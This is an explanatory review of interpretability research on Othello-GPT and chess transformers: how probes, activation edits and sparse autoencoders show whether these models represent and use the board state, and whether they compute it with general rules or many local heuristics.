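# Board-state world models and move-rule heuristics in Othello- and chess-playing transformers

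## The games, the models and the disagreement

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model, Othello-GPT, receives the squares on which the players put their discs, in order, and learns to predict the next one. It never receives the board or the rules, yet its top guess is nearly always a legal move.

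Researchers have since used the model, and similar ones for chess, as test cases in a wider argument about language models. One side holds that a network trained only to continue sequences can develop an internal model of whatever produced them. The other suspects that it only learns correlations, which Li and colleagues call surface statistics. Board games suit this argument because the moves played so far determine exactly one position, which a short program can compute. Researchers can then compare that position, square by square, with any board they think they have found inside the network.

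### Othello

Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each disc has a black side and a white side. A move is legal only if it encloses a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The enclosed discs then flip. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* use the term "outflanking" for enclosing discs this way, and most papers on Othello-GPT use "flanking". A move can flank several lines at once, and all of them flip. Flips do not set off further flips, even if they leave another line enclosed. A player with no legal move forfeits the turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

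Othello players name a square by its column, A to H from left to right, and its row, 1 to 8 from top to bottom. At the start White has discs on D4 and E5 and Black has discs on D5 and E4. Black moves first. One possible opening goes like this:

| Position | Black discs | White discs | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | D5, E4 | D4, E5 | Black: C4, D3, E6, F5 |
| After Black plays D3 | D3, D4, D5, E4 | E5 | White: C3, C5, E3 |
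| After White plays C5 | D3, D4, E4 | C5, D5, E5 | Black: B6, C6, D6, E6, F6 |
| After Black plays D6 | D3, D4, D5, D6, E4 | C5, E5 | White: C3, C7, E3, E7 |

Black plays D3, which puts the white disc on D4 between two black discs, on D3 and D5, so D4 turns black. White's C5 then turns D5 white, and Black's D6 turns it black again. The list of moves at this point is D3, C5, D6, which doesn't include D5 even though the disc there has changed colour twice.

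In a longer line, a move can flip discs further away. If White holds B4 to G4 and Black holds H4, a black disc on A4 flips six discs, the furthest six columns away. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) reports that a move in the standard game flips 2.2 discs on average. The last few moves are therefore not enough to determine the state of the board. It is easy to tell which squares are full, since a square stays full once played, but the colours are harder to work out because each one depends on which discs later moves enclosed, and that depended on the colours at the time.

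Square names differ between papers, so the same name may refer to different squares. Li and colleagues use the letter for the row, and the four opening moves they list (C5, D6, E3 and F4) belong to a mirror image of the standard start. Nanda numbers from 0 in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, so his neuron descriptions include a square called C0. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also has a C0. These differences don't affect arguments about flanking, because a line of squares remains a line when the board is mirrored or renumbered.

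### Othello-GPT

The model's vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are full from the start. There is no token for a forfeited turn, so the model must infer forfeits from the moves. For each position in the list of moves, the model outputs a probability for each of the 60 squares. It has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters, and it represents each position as a vector of 512 numbers.

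Li and colleagues trained two versions of the model. They trained the synthetic model on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. They trained the championship model on four-fifths of about 140,000 tournament games between people and kept the rest for validation. On games outside the training data, the synthetic model's top guess was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained network with random weights. Most later work uses the synthetic model or a copy trained the same way.

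To check whether the model had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a version of it on 20 million games after removing every game that opens with C5, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on test games was still only 0.02%. Some test positions may have appeared in training, since different move orders can lead to the same position, but the model receives only move lists, and those of the test games had not appeared.

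Random training games have a consequence that matters for nearly everything later. Training lowers the loss −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the move that actually came next. Suppose *K* moves are legal and the training games choose evenly among them. The average loss is then

−(1/*K*) Σ log *q*(*m*), summed over the legal moves *m*,

and it is smallest when every legal move gets probability 1/*K* and every other square gets 0. After Black's D3 the ideal output is one third each on C3, C5 and E3. Good moves earn nothing extra. The model only needs the set of legal moves, and a perfect model would still put two thirds of its probability on moves that the random player did not choose.

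(This depends on how the random games came about. Li and colleagues write that they sampled uniformly from the leaves of the game tree, that is, from all finished games. Taken literally, that would favour moves with more possible continuations, and the ideal output would not be uniform. But Nanda describes the games as a series of even choices among the legal moves, and Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, likewise describe uniform random play.)

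In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained their own copy of the design and scored its output on a scale where 1 matches the ideal exactly and 0 is even guessing over all moves. It scored 0.995. However, Cao and colleagues found that the total probability Othello-GPT places on illegal moves grows during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate, which measures only how often the single most probable move is illegal.

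### Looking inside the model

Each move in the list has its own vector of 512 numbers, called the *residual stream*. It starts as a representation of the move's token and its place in the list. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update and adds that update to it. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into the 60 probabilities. Because the updates are added together, researchers can split the final vector into the contributions of separate parts of the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relies heavily on this property.

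*Attention* is the part of a layer that carries information between positions in the list of moves. Each of Othello-GPT's layers has eight attention heads. A head gives weights to the current move and the earlier ones, and copies information from their residual streams into the current move's stream. It can use only what earlier layers computed at those positions, so a head in layer 3 cannot use what layer 6 computed about the previous move.

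The other part of a layer, the *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), works within a single position in the move sequence. In Othello-GPT each MLP has 2,048 neurons. An *MLP neuron* takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a function that mostly blocks low values. If the neuron fires, it adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how strongly it fired. It therefore acts like an if-then rule, though its condition can be messy and its output can affect many things at once.

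A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a finished model's activations. For a given square, it computes three scores, each a weighted sum of the model's 512 activation values, and picks the state with the highest score. The states can be labelled black, white and empty, or mine, yours and empty, relative to the player about to move. After Black plays D3, it is White's turn, so the white disc on E5 counts as mine. After White moves, the same disc counts as yours, although it is still white. The choice of labels affects what linear probes can find a lot.

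If a probe succeeds on games it did not train on, the activations contain the information in some form. But Nanda points out that the probe, rather than the model, may be computing the board. A powerful enough probe could recover the moves from the activations and compute the board from scratch. A linear probe therefore gives better evidence than a more flexible one, because a weighted sum can compute very little.

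In an *intervention*, a researcher changes a model's activations partway through a run and observes the effect on its output. Take the position after D3, with White to move, and suppose the researcher edits the residual stream so that a probe now reads the disc on D5 as white. On the real board, White may play C3, C5 or E3. On the edited board, C5 is no longer legal, but D2 and F3 are. If the model's predictions shift in just this way, then it was using whatever the edit changed. A probe alone cannot show this, because the activations might encode the board as a by-product that the rest of the model doesn't use.

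*Ablation* removes a part's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many positions. Singh and colleagues use both methods. If removing a neuron worsens the prediction of a particular move, the neuron was contributing to that prediction. A lack of effect is weaker evidence that the neuron wasn't involved, because another part may have compensated for its removal. Nanda saw hints of such backups in Othello-GPT and linked them to its training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too much on any one of them.

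### How chess differs

The first work was on chess. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on lists of chess moves. According to Li and colleagues, the model predicted legal moves with high accuracy and seemed from its predictions to keep track of the board. Toshniwal and colleagues did not look for a representation of the board in its activations.

Chess has more complicated rules than Othello, but its board is in one respect easier to follow. An ordinary move empties one square and fills another, and pieces never change colour. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a black knight on D4, whose presence can be read directly from the move history, whereas an Othello disc placed three moves ago may have flipped since. But a chess probe must distinguish thirteen possible states of a square (six kinds of piece in two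 colours, or empty) instead of three. Legality can also depend on the whole board, because a move that exposes one's own king to attack is illegal. And when the training games come from people, the ideal output is no longer uniform over the legal moves. The model predicts better if it learns which moves people like to play, and even if it estimates how strong the players are, so its activations may hold a good deal besides the position.

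### Three questions

Li and colleagues opened their paper with a choice between two pictures: the network memorises surface statistics, or it relies on internal representations of the process behind the sequences. Later work has made that choice look too coarse. It runs together three questions:

1. Do the activations contain the board? That is, can a simple probe recover the state of every square?
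2. Does the model use that board when it predicts moves, or would the predictions stay the same without it?
3. How does the model compute the board, and the legal moves from it: by a short general procedure, or by many local rules?

There is now strong evidence that the model trained on synthetic games contains and uses a representation of the board, with some exceptions late in the game. Most of the current disagreement is about how the computation works.

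A conventional Othello program would update the board with one general procedure. Starting from the new disc, it would search in each of the eight directions, pass over the opponent's discs until it reached one of the player's own, and flip the discs in between. The same few lines of code work for every square, and running them once per move gives the current board. Othello-GPT has too few layers to replay a game this way. Each board depends on the one before, so updating it move by move would take about as many layers as the longest game has moves, as Nanda and colleagues note. The longest game has 60 moves, and the model has 8 layers. The model might still use another general method, such as a single mechanism that detects flanked lines in the same way all over the board.

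A local rule, by contrast, might be that if someone has just played D3, and D4 and D5 are full, then D4 probably belongs to the player who just moved. This rule gets the opening move in the table right, but the same shape one column to the right needs a separate rule. It can also be wrong, as when D4 and D5 both belong to the opponent and D6 is empty, so that the new disc flanked along some other line. A rule like this, which covers a limited set of cases and is fallible on its own, is a heuristic. If the model adds up the outputs of a great many heuristics and no short procedure underlies them, its computation is a *bag of heuristics*. Close study of the model's neurons has mostly supported this description.

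Othello-GPT could compute the board with many local rules and still have a real representation of it. Enough overlapping rules about particular squares can together produce a correct board, and later layers can use that board however it was computed.

Whether the result counts as a world model depends partly on the definition. Chawla and colleagues use the term for an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. In Othello that state is the board, and the definition doesn't specify how the model computes it, so a bag of heuristics can qualify. Li and colleagues described world models as understandable models of the process that produces the sequences, which in Othello includes the rule for flipping discs. Someone who reads this strictly could accept every experimental result and still doubt that a thousand square-by-square rules amount to a model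 of that process.

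## Reading the board from the activations

Both the loose and the strict definitions of a world model require the activations to represent the board. Li and colleagues looked for this representation by training separate probes on the activations after each of the eight layers. They trained the probes on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest.

They started with linear probes and the obvious labels: black, white and empty. These probes did badly. On the synthetic model their error rate never fell below 20%. On an untrained network with random weights it was 27 to 29%, so training the network on 20 million games had made the board only slightly easier to read. (Answering "empty" every time gives an error rate of 47%. Probes on an untrained network can beat that because even random weights pass on some information about the moves.)

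A slightly more powerful probe has two layers. It computes a set of weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and then takes weighted sums of the results. On the synthetic model, its error rate fell to 1.7% of squares after layer 7, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network. On the championship model, its lowest error rate was 9.4%, after layer 4, compared with 25.8% on the untrained network.

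Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear way. Their finding that it represents the board has held up, but whether that representation is linear turned out to depend on how the squares are labeled.

### Mine, yours and empty

Nanda and colleagues switched to the labels mine, yours and empty. Linear probes trained with these labels on the same synthetic model classified 90.9% of squares correctly at the first layer and 99.6% at the best layer. Linear probes for black, white and empty stayed at about 75%. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own copy of the model and matched the accuracy for mine, yours and empty to within 0.1 percentage points at every layer.

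The table gives error rates in percent after each layer. The last column comes from Hazineh and colleagues, and the other four from Li and colleagues.

| Layer | Linear, black/white/empty, untrained | Linear, black/white/empty, trained | Two-layer, black/white/empty, untrained | Two-layer, black/white/empty, trained | Linear, mine/yours/empty, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 | 9.2 |
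| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

A small calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Take a square with a disc on it. Let *m* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let *p* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Finally, let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then *c* = *p* × *m*:

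| About to move | Disc | *p* | *m* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | yours | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | mine | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose the activations contain *p* and *m*, and a linear probe computes the score *ap* + *bm* + *k*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black rows require *a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0, which add to give *k* > 0. The two white rows require *a* − *b* + *k* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0, which add to give *k* < 0, so no choice of weights satisfies all four rows. A two-layer probe can compute *c*, because *c* equals |*p* + *m*| − 1 in every row, and the probe can form |*p* + *m*| by replacing negative values of *p* + *m* and −*p* − *m* with zero and adding the results. Li and colleagues' two-layer probes had probably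 learned to do this.

The calculation also fits the 75%. A linear probe can recognise empty squares, which make up roughly half the board on average over a game. If it gets all of those right and half of the rest, it scores about 75%. The model could also have stored absolute colour in a separate direction, but linear probes would then have found it, and their poor results suggest that it didn't.

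"Mine" and "yours" are also more useful labels than "black" and "white" for the model's task. The model predicts moves for both players, and a legal move for either player must enclose the other's discs. As Hazineh and colleagues point out, applying this rule only requires knowing which discs are one's own and which are the opponent's. With black and white, the later layers would need two versions of each computation or would have to account for whose turn it is each time.

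Probes can tell whether a square is empty several layers before they can tell who owns a disc. Nanda and colleagues trained a probe only to separate empty squares from full ones, and it reached 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads, before any MLP had run.

They also found, unexpectedly, that a linear probe can tell which discs the latest move flipped. A move flips only about two discs, so a probe that always answered "not flipped" would be right about 97% of the time. They therefore used the F1 score instead of accuracy. F1 is high only if a probe finds most of the flipped discs and raises few false alarms, and it rose from 75 at the first layer to 97 at the sixth, out of 100. The flipped discs are the difference between the previous board and the current one, which a program that updated the board move by move would need. But the model has too few layers to work that way,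 and the researchers treat the finding as a hint about a method they had not yet worked out.

### Is the probe computing the board?

Probing the untrained network is one way to check whether the probe, rather than the model, works out the board. The untrained network's activations also carry some information about the moves, so a two-layer probe that could compute the board from the moves should do well on them, but it gets about a quarter of the squares wrong. The check is imperfect because random weights may make the moves harder to use than they are in a trained network.

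(Nanda and colleagues' own untrained baseline is less helpful. They report an accuracy of 34 to 37%, which is worse than always answering "empty", so the comparison with 99% probably looks more dramatic than it should.)

The simplicity of linear probes is a stronger argument. Whether a disc has flipped depends on what was at both ends of a line, and on every square between them, when an earlier move was played. If a weighted sum of the activations can identify the flips correctly, the network must have already done most of the computation.

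That leaves open how much of a probe's accuracy depends on tracking flips. Many discs still have the colour they started with. After D3, C5 and D6, for example, someone who ignored flips would get every square right except D4. To measure how accurate a guess can be without tracking flips, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on simple facts about the moves, with no access to the network. Given only the square and the move number, they reached 62%. This almost matches the 61.8% that Nanda and colleagues got by guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game. When Garg added who had played on the square and how long ago, accuracy rose to 80% for black, white and empty and 81% for mine, yours and empty. Garg calls this the floor, and it is roughly the accuracy one would get by assuming that discs never flip.

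Garg then asked how much of the gap between the floor and a perfect score each probe closes:

(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor)

The linear probe for black, white and empty scored 74%, below the floor, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear probe for mine, yours and empty scored 99% and closed 92% of the gap. A linear classifier given the same simple facts reached only 80% on those labels, so the probe is unlikely to have supplied the other 19 points itself.

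Garg's two-layer probes for black, white and empty closed only 45% of the gap, but this is limited evidence against Li and colleagues' original result because Garg trained on fewer positions, about 4,700 per square. Garg's probes reached 89% accuracy, compared with 98% for Li and colleagues. An accuracy of 98% would close about 90% of the gap, ignoring differences between the two sets of positions. Garg says these probe scores are lower bounds. Richer facts about the moves, still without flips, might raise the floor.

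Singh and colleagues asked whether the model stores a second copy of the board. They trained linear probes on the activations after layer 5 from 50,000 games and got 99.4% accuracy. Such a probe needs two directions per square to tell three states apart. They removed those directions from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was 33%, the same as random guessing. They conclude that the linear representation is unique.

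The size of this drop is a bit puzzling, because a probe that always predicted "empty" should score well above 33% over a whole game, unless the three states count equally in the average. Still, if there were a second linear copy, the new probe should have found it. The result doesn't rule out a copy that linear probes can't detect.

### Smaller models and other models

The board is partly readable even in tiny networks. Hazineh and colleagues trained versions of Othello-GPT with between one and eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves 94.9% of the time. Linear probes classified about 91% of squares correctly after the first layer of the eight-layer model, and did about as well after the first layer of a one-layer model.

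One layer closes about half the gap left by Garg's floor of 81%. So one round of attention and one MLP can account for many flips, though far from all of them. The remaining layers of the full model reduce the error rate from 9% to less than 1%.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended this work in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, training seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. On the full synthetic dataset, each model's top guess was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. In the abstract, they report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding" and call this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes gave.

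Yuan and Søgaard took the final-layer activations of two models on the same games and looked for a linear map *W* that turns one set into the other, by minimising ‖*WF*₁ − *F*₂‖. They didn't probe squares, so the 99% figure is not the share of squares decoded correctly. In the supervised version, they gave the method pairs of activations from the same point in the same game. In the unsupervised version, they left out this pairing, trained *W* against a second network that classified activations as mapped or real, and then refined the result. They then measured how similar the mapped activations were to the real ones. For the pairs of models they list, the similarities range from 69% to 93% with supervision and from 73% to 97% without it.

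This comparison is between two models, not between a model and the true board. Two models could match because both represent the board, but also because both represent the move number or the square just played. Yuan and Søgaard also didn't compare the versions that had mastered the game. They used versions trained on 20,000 games, which still made illegal predictions 24% to 38% of the time on synthetic games. BART and Mistral had the highest similarity, 97%, but each was wrong on about a third of moves, so what they share can't be a representation of the board accurate enough for legal play.

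The study suggests that models with quite different designs develop similar activations when they train on the same games. In a few examples, the square whose embedding is closest to that of the predicted move is also next to it on the board. But the linear probes give stronger evidence that a model represents the state of every square.

### Do the squares share anything?

A set of linear probes treats the board as 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. It gives no reason why "D4 is mine" should have anything in common with "D5 is mine", or with "D4 is yours". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for common parts. They used an idea that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 for representing which item fills which role. In Othello the squares are the roles,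 and mine, yours and empty are the things that fill them. (The authors call these three states "colours" for short.)

Their probe learns one vector *r* for each square and one vector *f* for each colour. These stay the same for all positions. For each new position, it computes a matrix *B* from the model's 512 activation values, using only weighted sums. The score for colour *c* on square *s* is then

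*r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*𝒸 = Σᵢ Σⱼ *r*ₛ[*i*] · *B*[*i*, *j*] · *f*𝒸[*j*]

and the probe picks the colour with the highest score. In the version that the authors study most, each square vector has 52 numbers and each colour vector has 2, so *B* is a 52×2 matrix. The probe needs 64 × 52 numbers for the squares, 3 × 2 for the colours and 52 × 2 × 512 to compute *B*, which makes 56,582 parameters. The ordinary linear probes need 192 × 512 = 98,304. Both kinds get about 99% of squares right.

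Most of this saving comes from removing a redundancy in the colour scores, not from shared structure. Choosing among three colours takes only two independent scores, since adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change which is highest. An ordinary linear probe could therefore drop a third of its directions, leaving 65,536 parameters. Sharing accounts only for the further reduction to 56,582. If the square vectors have 64 numbers instead of 52, the new probe is the old one written differently, as Lee and colleagues explain.

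To check whether any compression would have worked as well, the trained linear probes were compressed with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method that keeps only the most important directions. At the same number of parameters as the new probe, their accuracy fell to 85%, and getting back to 99% took about 50% more parameters. This favours the split into squares and colours, but the comparison is a little uneven because the new probe was trained at its small size, while the linear probes were compressed after training.

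More interestingly, each square now has a vector that can be compared with the others. For each square, Lee and colleagues looked up the squares with the closest vectors. About 60% of these were its neighbours on the board, and most of the others were on the same row, column or diagonal. The probe received 64 labels but not the layout of the board, so it could have learned any arrangement of them.

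Some of this might come from Othello itself, since the states of neighbouring squares are related in real positions. To test this, the authors trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, which they made by giving each combination of square and colour a random vector and adding up the 64 vectors for each real position. They trained another probe on boards with randomly chosen colours. Then they measured how well the distance between two squares, in rows and columns, predicts how similar the probe's vectors for those squares are. Distance explained 54% of the variation for Othello-GPT, 24% for the artificial activations and 3% for the random boards. So a fair part of the pattern comes from the positions, but Othello-GPT's activations add a good deal.

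Lee and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what their probe had found. To change square *s* from one colour to another, they computed

Δ*B* = *r*ₛ (*f*_new − *f*_old)ᵀ

then converted this into a change in the 512 activation values and added it to the residual stream at every layer. On 1,000 held-out positions, they compared the moves to which the model now gave more than 1% probability with the legal moves on the edited board. There were almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. But editing with ordinary linear probes worked about as well. The test shows that the split into squares and colours preserves what matters to the model, and it gives no reason to think that the model itself makes that split. The authors say explicitly that they are not claiming this.

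### Looking without labels

All these probes find only what they are trained to find. A researcher who trains probes for 192 square states gets 192 directions, but those directions may not be the units the model computes with.

*Sparse autoencoders* are networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. If the state of each square were a basic unit of the model, one might expect each of the 192 states to turn up as a feature. Early experiments found few that did. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* looked for single features that identify the state of a square with few false alarms and few misses, and found them for only 33 of the 192 states. In the first count, only 9 of the 180 states that linear probes could identify had such a feature, and all 9 were for empty squares, which can be identified without knowing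 about flips.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders each on an Othello model and a chess model, reading the residual stream after layer 6. They used two measures:

- *Coverage* asks how well single features match single squares. For each state of each square, it takes the F1 score of the best feature, and then averages these scores.
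- *Board reconstruction* allows features to work together. It first uses 1,000 labelled games to find features that are reliable when active, meaning that a particular square has a particular state at least 95% of the time. On another 1,000 games, it marks a state as present whenever any of its reliable features is active, and computes the F1 score for the whole board.

Neither measure scores empty squares. These are the best results for each method, on a scale from 0 to 1:

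| Method | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The autoencoders recover most of the board, but rarely as one feature per square. A feature might be active only when D4 and D5 both hold my discs. It would reliably indicate that D4 is mine, but it would miss every position where D4 is mine and D5 isn't. Enough features like this can together cover the board. This explains how an experiment that required a single feature for each state could find so little, even though linear probes recover the board from the same model almost perfectly.

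These results are poor evidence that the model itself works with combinations of squares, though it may. Training penalizes sparse autoencoders for using many features at once, and one feature for a common pair of discs incurs a smaller penalty than two features for single discs. Sparse autoencoders may therefore learn features for combinations even if the model stores each square separately.

These results are better evidence that the board representation is not an artifact of linear probes, because the autoencoders learned their features without board labels. Karvonen and colleagues used labels only afterwards, to match features to squares, and the same matching recovered almost nothing from a network with random weights. The autoencoders still scored below linear probes, at 0.95 against 0.99 in Othello and 0.85 against 0.98 in chess. The researchers take this gap to suggest that the autoencoders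 miss some of what the model represents.

### Readable but perhaps unused

A model may represent the board in its activations without using it to choose the next move. Hazineh and colleagues think they found such a case in their one-layer models, where editing the readable board did not change the predicted moves as it should have. In the full model, linear probes are most accurate in the last two layers, but editing the board there had no effect on the next move, while editing it in the middle layers did. They suggest that the model finishes computing the board around the middle layers and has already used it by the last ones. High probe accuracy in a late layer may then only reflect information left over from earlier layers, since the residual stream carries information forward unless something removes it.

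Nanda and colleagues noticed another problem late in the game. If the model works out the legal moves from the board, it should compute the board first. To check this, they found the first layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right and the first layer at which the model's top guesses were exactly the legal moves. They obtained the guesses by applying the model's final step to the residual stream after each layer. Up to about move 30, the board was right no later than the moves. After that, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, increasingly often towards the end of the game. This also happened with looser criteria than a perfect board. They suggest that the model may have simpler ways of finding legal moves in the endgame, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal anyway.

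## Changing the internal board and watching the predicted moves

Editing the board that probes find in the activations shows whether the model uses it to predict moves.

### One edit, step by step

After Black opens with D3, Black has discs on D3, D4, D5 and E4, and White has one on E5. White moves next, so a probe classifies D4 as "yours". The researcher edits the residual stream at the latest move until the probe classifies D4 as "mine" and every other square as before, then runs the remaining layers. The input moves stay the same, so any change in the predictions comes from the edit.

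White's legal moves on the two boards follow from the rules:

| White plays | Next discs along the line | Real board | Edited board |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | D4, E5 | legal | illegal, since D4 is now white |
| C5 | D5, E5 | legal | legal |
| E3 | E4, E5 | legal | legal |
| D2 | D3, D4 | illegal | legal |
| D6 | D5, D4 | illegal | legal |
| F4 | E4, D4 | illegal | legal |

If the model uses the edited information, it should stop predicting C3, start predicting D2, D6 and F4, and still predict C5 and E3. No legal game reaches the edited board, because a board has five discs only after Black's first move, which always leaves four black discs and one white one.

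The usual score is an *error count*, the number of moves wrongly included plus the number wrongly omitted. If the edit had no effect and the model still predicted C3, C5 and E3, it would wrongly include one move and omit three, for a count of four. The baseline is the average count over many test positions when no edit is made.

To count errors, researchers must turn the model's probabilities into a set of moves. Li et al. and Nanda et al. take the *N* most probable moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board (five here). Every illegal move in that set displaces a legal one, so it produces two errors, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move left out.

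### Editing with gradients

Li and colleagues made their edits with two-layer probes, which don't offer a single direction to push in. They used gradient descent instead. Let *x* be the activations, *B*′ the desired board, and *L* the probe's loss, which is low when the probe reads *B*′ from *x*. They repeatedly applied

*x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

where α sets the step size. When researchers train a probe, they hold the activations fixed and adjust the probe. Here the probe stayed fixed and the activations moved.

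They edited the activations after layer 4, let layer 5 run, edited its output too, and continued up to layer 8. A single edit seemed unlikely to last, because later layers also draw on information about the old board that the edit didn't change. In one of their examples, the layer after the first edit restored the original colour of C4, and the change held only after they had repeated the edit in later layers. The starting layer also mattered, because the earliest layers don't yet have a reliable representation of the board, and after the last ones the model has too little computation left to work out new moves.

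On 1,000 test cases with boards that legal play can reach, the average error count was 0.12, compared with a baseline of 2.68. On 1,000 cases with unreachable boards, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Since errors come in pairs, the top-ranked moves must have been exactly the right set in at least 94% of the first group and 97% of the second.

This is strong evidence that later layers use the information that the edits change. The unreachable boards also rule out the possibility that the model does without a board by recognising whole positions from training, but they don't rule out local rules. A rule that makes D2 legal whenever D3 is yours and D4 is mine gives the right answer on any board, reachable or not. A large enough collection of such rules would pass the test as well as one general procedure. The test also begins after the model has worked out most of the board, so it can't show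 how the model did that.

Li and colleagues used the same edits to see which squares matter for a particular prediction. They edited each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the synthetic model, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. If the move flanked several discs in a row, only the nearest one mattered. This follows from the rules, because flipping the nearest disc leaves the new disc with no opponent's disc next to it on that line, while flipping one further along still leaves the line ending in one of the player's own discs.

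A move that flanks discs along two lines stays legal when an edit breaks one of them. A square can therefore have no effect on a prediction even if the model uses it, so it is hard to tell from such maps whether the model uses all 64 squares. In the championship model, many more squares had large effects. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since good moves depend on more of the board than legal ones do. But probes recovered the board state less accurately from this model, so the edits may also have changed more than intended.

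### Adding a vector

Once the labels are mine, yours and empty, each state of a square has its own direction, and an edit takes one step:

*x* ← *x* + α*v*

Here *v* is the probe's direction for the desired state and α is the strength of the edit. Nanda had distrusted the gradient method because it can easily push activations far from those the model normally produces. In his first attempts, he edited a single layer, usually layer 4, by flipping the sign of the activations' component along the mine-minus-yours direction. This mostly worked, though he sometimes had to adjust the strength or edit layer 3 instead.

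The new probabilities were not quite right, however. Moves that were already legal and moves that became legal should be equally probable on the edited board, but the former had log probabilities of about −2 (roughly 14%) and the latter about −4 (2%). Illegal moves were near −11 (0.002%). An error count based on the most probable moves would miss this discrepancy, because legal moves still rank above illegal ones. Nanda suggests that the model computes the board across several layers, so editing one layer changes only part of it, and that training with dropout has left backup copies.

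Nanda and colleagues then added the vector at every layer. The table compares their results with those of the gradient edits. "Erasing" means making an occupied square empty.

| Edit | Average errors | Without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Gradient, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Vector, changing colour (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.10 | 2.72 |
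| Vector, erasing a disc (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.02 | 2.73 |
| Vector, after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.11 | 1.99 |
| Vector, removing "flipped" (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.49 | 1.69 |

Adding one vector works as well as the gradient method, which suggests that the edits made with two-layer probes had been changing the same linear representation indirectly. The predictions changed reliably only if the edits covered enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use what earlier layers wrote before the edit, or that the model may partly compensate for the edit, as language models sometimes do.

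In the endgame, the model sometimes finds the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. But editing the board after move 30 still makes the final predictions match the edited board almost perfectly, so the model still uses its board representation, whatever shortcut it has. Hazineh and colleagues got weaker results late in the game and suspected that the model relies on surface statistics there. They took two possible moves from the same position, edited the activations after one move to match the board after the other, and compared the outputs over 50 games. They edited only one layer at a time, which may explain the difference.

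In the last row of the table, the researchers chose a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction. This removed about 70% of the errors, compared with 96% for changing the colour directly. A disc that has just flipped always belongs to the player who just moved, so it is always "yours". The "flipped" direction may therefore overlap with the "yours" direction, and subtracting it may work partly by changing the colour, so this result doesn't establish that the model uses a separate record of flips.

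There is less evidence of this kind about the rules than about the board. Cao and colleagues found that linear probes can detect from the activations whether the latest move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke. They leave editing the probes' directions to future work.

### Side effects

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls an edit *complete* if it fully changes the target property and *selective* if it leaves other properties alone. The error counts mostly test completeness. Lee and colleagues, for example, kept only edits that should change the set of legal moves, but an edit that should leave that set unchanged is a better test of selectivity.

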